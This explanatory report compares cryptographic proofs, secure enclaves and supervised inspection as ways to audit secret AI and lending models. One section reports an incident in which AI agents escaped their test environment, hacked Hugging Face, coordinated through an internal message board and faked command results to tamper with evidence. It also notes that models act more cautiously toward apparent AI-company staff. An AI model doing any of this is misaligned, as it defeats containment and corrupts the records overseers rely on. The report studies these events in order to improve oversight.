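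The commitment should also cover more than the weights. In Song's design, it includes the number formats, the hidden system prompt, the rule for choosing words and the rule for when to stop. A provider that changed its system prompt after an audit would have to publish a new commitment, so users would know that something had changed. The commitment doesn't cover filters and summaries produced by other models unless the provider commits to those models separately. The design also can't guarantee that information from outside tools is true. If the lender's model looked up a credit record, a proof could show that it used the record, but not that the record was correct.

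The lender can include its approval threshold and its rule for filling in a missing income in the committed program, but not its employees' decisions. Suppose the model approves 62% of group A and 58% of group B, a gap of 4 points, which is within the tolerance. If employees then refuse 4 of every 58 group B applicants the model approved, and none from group A, only 54% of group B get loans. The real gap is then 8 points, even though every proof about the model is valid.

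The lender could close this gap in coverage by committing to each final decision as well as the model's decision, and proving how many decisions its employees reversed in each group. Applicants could check that the committed final decision matches the letter they received. This extends the separate commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed.

### Errors in the proof software

Developers often write the calculation they want to prove as a program, which software called a toolchain translates into equations. If the toolchain leaves out an equation, a provider may be able to prove a false result. Ordinary tests don't reveal the mistake, because correct calculations satisfy the remaining equations too.

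In *Lie to Me*, Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes by giving toolchains calculations known to be false. For the lender, they would run the program on one applicant it approves and one it refuses, then combine the first applicant's application with the second's decision and a mixture of the intermediate numbers. A correct toolchain must reject the combination. The researchers found 13 bugs, seven of them affecting soundness, in four general-purpose toolchains (Circom, Corset, gnark and Noir). One bug in Noir earned a $70,000 reward. With the same testing budget, an earlier tool that used only honest calculations found none of the soundness failures that the false ones revealed.

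That count doesn't apply to Sable or FlashProve, which have their own software. Solberg tested Sable similarly by altering every message of a proof in turn and by using the wrong weights, and the verifier had to reject each attempt. Solberg also constructed a false calculation in which a number wrapped around the prime. The verifier rejected it, but accepted the same proof once Solberg removed a single check from the software, a limit on the size of that number.

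Most of these systems use the Fiat–Shamir method, and their security estimates assume that its hash function is truly random. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail for a standard proof system that chains sumchecks through a calculation. For any particular hash function, someone can design a program that the system will accept a false proof about.

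The program has to be specially designed, so the result doesn't show that anyone can forge a proof about the lender's formula. But it gives the auditor a good reason to review the program that the lender proposes to prove, or to specify it themselves. An auditor who doesn't need to convince anyone else can also avoid the method by choosing the random questions in a live exchange.

Computer-checked mathematics removes some of these risks. FlashProve's makers proved their protocol secure in Lean, but Solberg notes that they only tested the C++ and GPU programs that run it. An auditor can reduce the remaining risk by rechecking some of the protocol's proofs with the slow verifier written in Lean.

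Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, shows in detail where such checking ends. The system in question proves changes to a database protected by a tree of hashes, and its security depends on three things:

- The protocol must rarely accept a false claim.
- The equations must accept exactly the valid changes.
- The tree must not allow two different entries in the same place.

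A computer checked parts of the arguments for the protocol and the equations, and Kim proved the rest on paper. The claim that the tree allows only one entry per place is an assumption, because the hash function in the working software has collisions that are easy to find. All the error rates are for a live exchange, so they don't cover the Fiat–Shamir step.

Kim also gives an example of a true but insufficient theorem. A theorem about correctly encoded inputs would still hold if the system lacked an essential equation, because correct inputs satisfy that equation anyway. But a dishonest prover can encode its inputs incorrectly. "Formally verified" is therefore a useful label only if someone has read the theorem and checked which inputs and which parts of the software it covers.

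### Who chooses the property

Each of the nine schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed certifies a single property. Four certify accuracy, three certify fairness between groups, one certifies fairness to individuals, and one certifies the privacy of the training data. A provider that is allowed to choose among them will naturally choose one its model can pass.

Whether the lender can prove its model fair depends on which definition of fairness it chooses. Suppose the model approves 72% of higher-income applicants and 42% of lower-income ones in both groups. The lender can then prove that it treats people with the same income alike. It can't prove that the two groups' overall approval rates are within 5 points of each other, because two-thirds of group A have higher incomes, but only two-fifths of group B do.

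One way to meet the tolerance is to approve 47% of lower-income applicants from B and leave everything else alone:

0.4 × 72% + 0.6 × 47% = 57%,

which is 5 points below A's 62%. But lower-income applicants from A would still have an approval rate of 42%, so the lender could no longer prove that it treats people with the same income alike. Alternatively, it could reduce the difference between the income bands from 30 points to less than 19 for everyone. That would satisfy both conditions, but the lender would have to approve more people with low incomes, refuse more people with high ones, or both. If income predicts repayment, it would lose money.

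Cryptography can't determine which of these outcomes is best. The dispute over COMPAS was also about the choice of measure. A legislator or regulator has to choose the property and give reasons, preferably before the lender commits to a model. One proof can cover several conditions if some model can meet them all. The regulator can also ask the lender to prove the value of each measure, rather than just that the model passes, which reveals more about the model but makes the compromises visible.

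### How many proofs before the weights leak

Even a commitment that hides the weights may do so for only a limited number of proofs. Systems such as FlashProve encode the weights with polynomials, and each proof reveals a few values of the encoded data. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials prevent those values from leaking information about the weights, but only until too many values have been revealed.

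Suppose the secret weight is 7 and the lender hides it in the line 7 + 5x, where 5 is a random number. The value at x = 1 is 12, which by itself is compatible with any weight. The value at x = 2 is 17, and the two together reveal the secret:

2 × 12 − 17 = 7.

A polynomial with more random numbers can withstand more openings, but takes more space.

Solberg puts the limit for one FlashProve commitment at 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests. A service that handles a million requests a day would reach that limit in less than 17 days if it proved every answer, or in about 45 years if it proved one in 1,000. The provider would then need a new commitment with new random numbers, and the old audit would no longer apply unless the provider showed that the new commitment contains the same weights.

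If the lender used Sable to prove each of its 9,300 decisions separately, two yearly audits would produce 18,600 proofs, just short of the 19,000 that reveal the weights. Song's commitment is meant to support any number of proofs, because each proof checks the necessary weights without showing the verifier the encoded values. But Song has not yet proved that the newest version of the system is fully zero-knowledge.

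A provider can also leak information by failing to produce a proof. If the lender served the usual version of its model but proved the integer version, it could not prove an answer on which the two disagreed. Disagreements are most likely when two answers have almost the same score, so each failure would suggest that an applicant was close to the threshold. Song shows that if rounding differences cause any such failures, someone who sends enough queries can use them to learn about the hidden calculation.

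Song's rounding tolerances are meant to make every honest calculation provable. In tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million pieces of honest calculation fell outside the tolerances. The target for the whole service is at most one failure in about a million answers, including answers to prompts designed to cause a failure.

Zero knowledge also doesn't protect what the lender discloses on purpose. If the lender returns exact scores, the auditor can still solve for the weights. Even if the lender returns only passes and failures, an auditor who can ask whether the gap is below 8 points, then 4, then 6, can find its value in a few steps. The lender and the auditor should therefore agree in advance on how many such questions the audit allows.

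## Trusted hardware and supervised inspection

If the lender used a large language model, proving all 9,300 of its decisions would take a graphics processor about a day, and the proofs would cover only a claim specified in advance. The lender has two main alternatives. It can run its model and the auditor's tests together inside a protected chip, where neither side can read the other's material, or it can let the auditor work with the model under supervision on the lender's premises.

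### An audit inside a protected chip

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a chip that can sign a statement identifying the program it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory, which should stop the computer's owner from reading it.

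Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe similar procedures for testing a secret model in an enclave. For the lender, the audit would work as follows:

1. The regulator and the lender agree on a test program. It runs the model on the 9,300 applications and outputs only the approval gap.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the program there.
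3. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes. The signed result is an attestation.
4. The regulator and the lender each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. They also send the chip a new random number to include in the attestation, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
5. The lender sends the encrypted weights and the regulator sends the encrypted applications. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
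6. The enclave runs the test and releases the gap, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, the program and the applications. It then shuts down and erases everything else.

The hashes are informative only if the regulator knows which software they belong to. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, the regulator can compile it and calculate the expected hash independently. Both sides have to trust the manufacturer for the lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, because that code is closed.

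If the lender also hides the code that runs its model, the regulator can't read that code to make sure it doesn't copy the applications and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting the hidden code call only functions on an approved list. These functions, such as one that adds two tables of numbers, can't send data anywhere.

Schnabl and colleagues tie real decisions to the audited model by running it in an enclave when it serves customers too. The enclave stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one, and every answer comes with a signed statement linking that answer to the audit result.

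### The overhead of the prototypes

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
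| Graphics processor without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the test in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on an ordinary processor without one, mainly because the enclave required a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as running the test on the graphics processor, but most of that difference comes from the type of processor, not the protection. Because memory was limited, the researchers also had to use a 4-bit version of the model, which got 51.4% of general-knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the graphics processor. They expect that an enclave with a graphics processor could reduce the overhead to about five times.

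Such hardware now exists. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines an Intel enclave with Nvidia's H100 and reports an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. The baseline appears to be the same protected hardware without the paper's attestation steps, so the figure would leave out the overhead of the protection itself. Trask and colleagues put that overhead at under 5%, but they cite Nvidia and did not measure it. If Nvidia is right, the lender's 9,300 decisions would take about 21 minutes of GPU time instead of 20. With a fivefold slowdown, they would take about 100 minutes.

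Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can also attest how a provider trained a model. A large training set doesn't fit in protected memory, so the program reads records in random order from an ordinary disk, where somebody could alter them. The enclave therefore hashes each record as it reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. In a simplified version, hashes of 17, 40 and 8 add up to 65 in any order, and altering a record would almost certainly change the total. The lender could use this to show which loan records it trained its model on.

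### Physical attacks

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.Fail, an attack on servers that use DDR5, the current generation of memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), someone with physical access to such a server can inspect the traffic between processor and memory and extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, even on fully updated machines. An attacker can use a stolen key to run AI software without protection and still pass Nvidia's checks. Battering RAM and WireTap, two similar attacks on older memory, had appeared a few weeks earlier. SC Media reported that TEE.Fail needs only cheap off-the-shelf electronics and that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

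The auditor therefore has to trust everyone with physical access to the machine as well as its manufacturer, because a valid signature may come from a stolen key. If the lender hosted the server, it could extract the key, test a fairer model and sign a statement that it had tested the real one. The server should be in a data centre run by someone with no stake in the result. Chantasantitam and colleagues did not design their system to withstand physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues, who wrote a few months before TEE.Fail, relied on memory encryption to stop such attacks. TEE.Fail targeted Intel's and AMD's enclaves, not the Amazon ones they used, but it makes relying on memory encryption harder to defend.

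Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that each side can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false result less likely, but it also makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one of the chips would expose the weights.

Rival governments may not trust any commercial chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a design for such governments. Simple devices on a data centre's network cables would record hashes of its traffic. The inspecting side would later pick random samples, and the owner would have to feed the original data into an isolated facility. Machines there, from different supply chains, would recompute the results and check one another. The design also depends on guards and physical inspections, which would be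 excessive for a lender.

### OpenMined's remote evaluations

OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops software that lets outside researchers answer specific questions about a closed AI system without seeing it or getting a copy. With its main program, PySyft, a researcher writes the analysis using mock data in the same format as the real data. After the owner reviews and approves the code, PySyft runs it on the real system and returns only the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* describes deployments with Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. Without an enclave, the researcher has to trust the owner to run the approved code on the real system.

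OpenMined tested PySyft with an enclave in 2024, together with Anthropic and the UK institute. In place of real secrets, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and computing took only 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the test, even though everyone involved was on the same call.

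The first test with real secrets on both sides followed in August 2026. In an ordinary black-box test, the provider sees every question. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that Google DeepMind wanted to prevent a model from seeing test questions in advance, because that would inflate its score. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with safety prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

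This secrecy still depended heavily on Google. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work there or at OpenMined, acknowledge that Gemini used proprietary functions that the evaluators could not fully inspect or restrict to an approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave was in Google's cloud. An evaluator who suspected Google of trying to read the prompts would want another company to host the machine. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

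### Reading rooms and embedded evaluators

Supervised inspection lets an auditor follow up on unexpected findings, which helps when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for and so can't write the test program. American courts have long used it in software lawsuits. The federal court in northern California has a model order that lets an expert read the other side's source code in a secured room, on a secured computer without internet access, and print only limited portions. A confidentiality agreement or court order determines whom the expert may tell about the code.

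In such a room, the lender's auditor could find a hidden step like the one in New York's DNA program. The auditor could learn nothing from the weights without a computer in the room that can run the model. The agreement should state in advance that the auditor may publish the approval gap, the number of applications and the method. Otherwise the lender could see an unfavourable gap and then call it a trade secret.

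An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer, alongside its staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this for the leading AI companies in September 2026. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

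Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. The access that auditors need may therefore make them less independent, because they may come to like the people who explain the system to them. Rotating the evaluators, or having someone outside review their conclusions, would reduce the problem.

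Embedded evaluators can also affect what they measure. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. An evaluator with an employee's account should therefore also test the model under other identities.

### The investigation at OpenAI

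In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software vulnerabilities when the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's law on reporting AI incidents didn't apply because it covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents". Outside investigators later worked on terms that OpenAI had agreed to.

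METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spread their six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. Their seven questions were:

- Which models took part?
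- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

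The investigators could not query the main model, which powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the events under different conditions to find out what had caused the behaviour.

The inspectors relied on records that OpenAI selected. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a broader, partly overlapping set of 1,196 for the third. To check whether the collection was complete, they picked 100 messages that agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The lender's auditor could check for missing records in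 the same way, by collecting refusal letters from applicants and looking for each one in the lender's records.

The AI that analysed the transcripts for METR was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran the other 5% of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed. The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, and at least 96 transcripts contained faked command results. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

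OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This is a useful safeguard, because investigators can withhold the statement if a company removes too much. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions.

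OpenAI's own report covers matters that the outsiders had no mandate to examine. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents using an internal service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but the public has only the company's word on how it handled the warnings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

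### Control over publication

In his proposal, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take what they learned to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

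Those measures address the reasonable fear of leaks without giving the company control over the findings. They also have drawbacks, since employees may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and a ban on working elsewhere would make scarce experts unavailable for other work. Another of Reuters' sources said that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, OpenAI redacted details about the main model's training that might help explain why the agents were so persistent.

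Because the company has an interest in how such disputes are settled, an audit contract could name an outside arbiter to read the disputed passages in confidence and decide what to remove. Similarly, in the Dun & Bradstreet case on credit checks, the EU's Court of Justice left it to a court or data-protection authority to weigh trade secrets.

### Choosing between proofs, enclaves and inspection

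The table compares the three methods for a lender that uses a large language model.

| | Cryptographic proof | Enclave | Supervised inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the auditor must trust | The makers of the proof software, and the cryptographic assumptions behind it | The chip's maker, the machine's host and the makers of the software inside | The company, to provide genuine and complete records |
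| What the auditor learns | Whether the stated claim is true | The output of the agreed program | Whatever the company shows |
| Cost of checking 9,300 decisions | About 24 hours of GPU time | Roughly 20 to 100 minutes of GPU time, plus code review | Days or weeks of experts' time |
| Possible questions | Those that someone has turned into equations | Any that both sides agree to run as a program | Any within the agreed scope, including new ones that come up |

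Enclaves and inspections are also riskier for the provider than a zero-knowledge proof. Someone who broke the chip's protection could steal the model's weights from an enclave, and an inspection requires the provider to trust the auditor to keep what they see confidential.

The lender's real formula is so small that proving its approval gap would take little computation, so an enclave would save little. An enclave would be more useful if the lender switched to a language model, or if the regulator wanted to keep its test applications secret for the next audit. Neither a proof nor an enclave would reveal why employees overrule the model, since nobody has written their reasons down as a program, but an inspector could ask them. If their answers suggested that staff distrust applicants from certain postcodes, the auditor could write a program that counts overrides by postcode and run it in an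 enclave on all of the lender's decisions.
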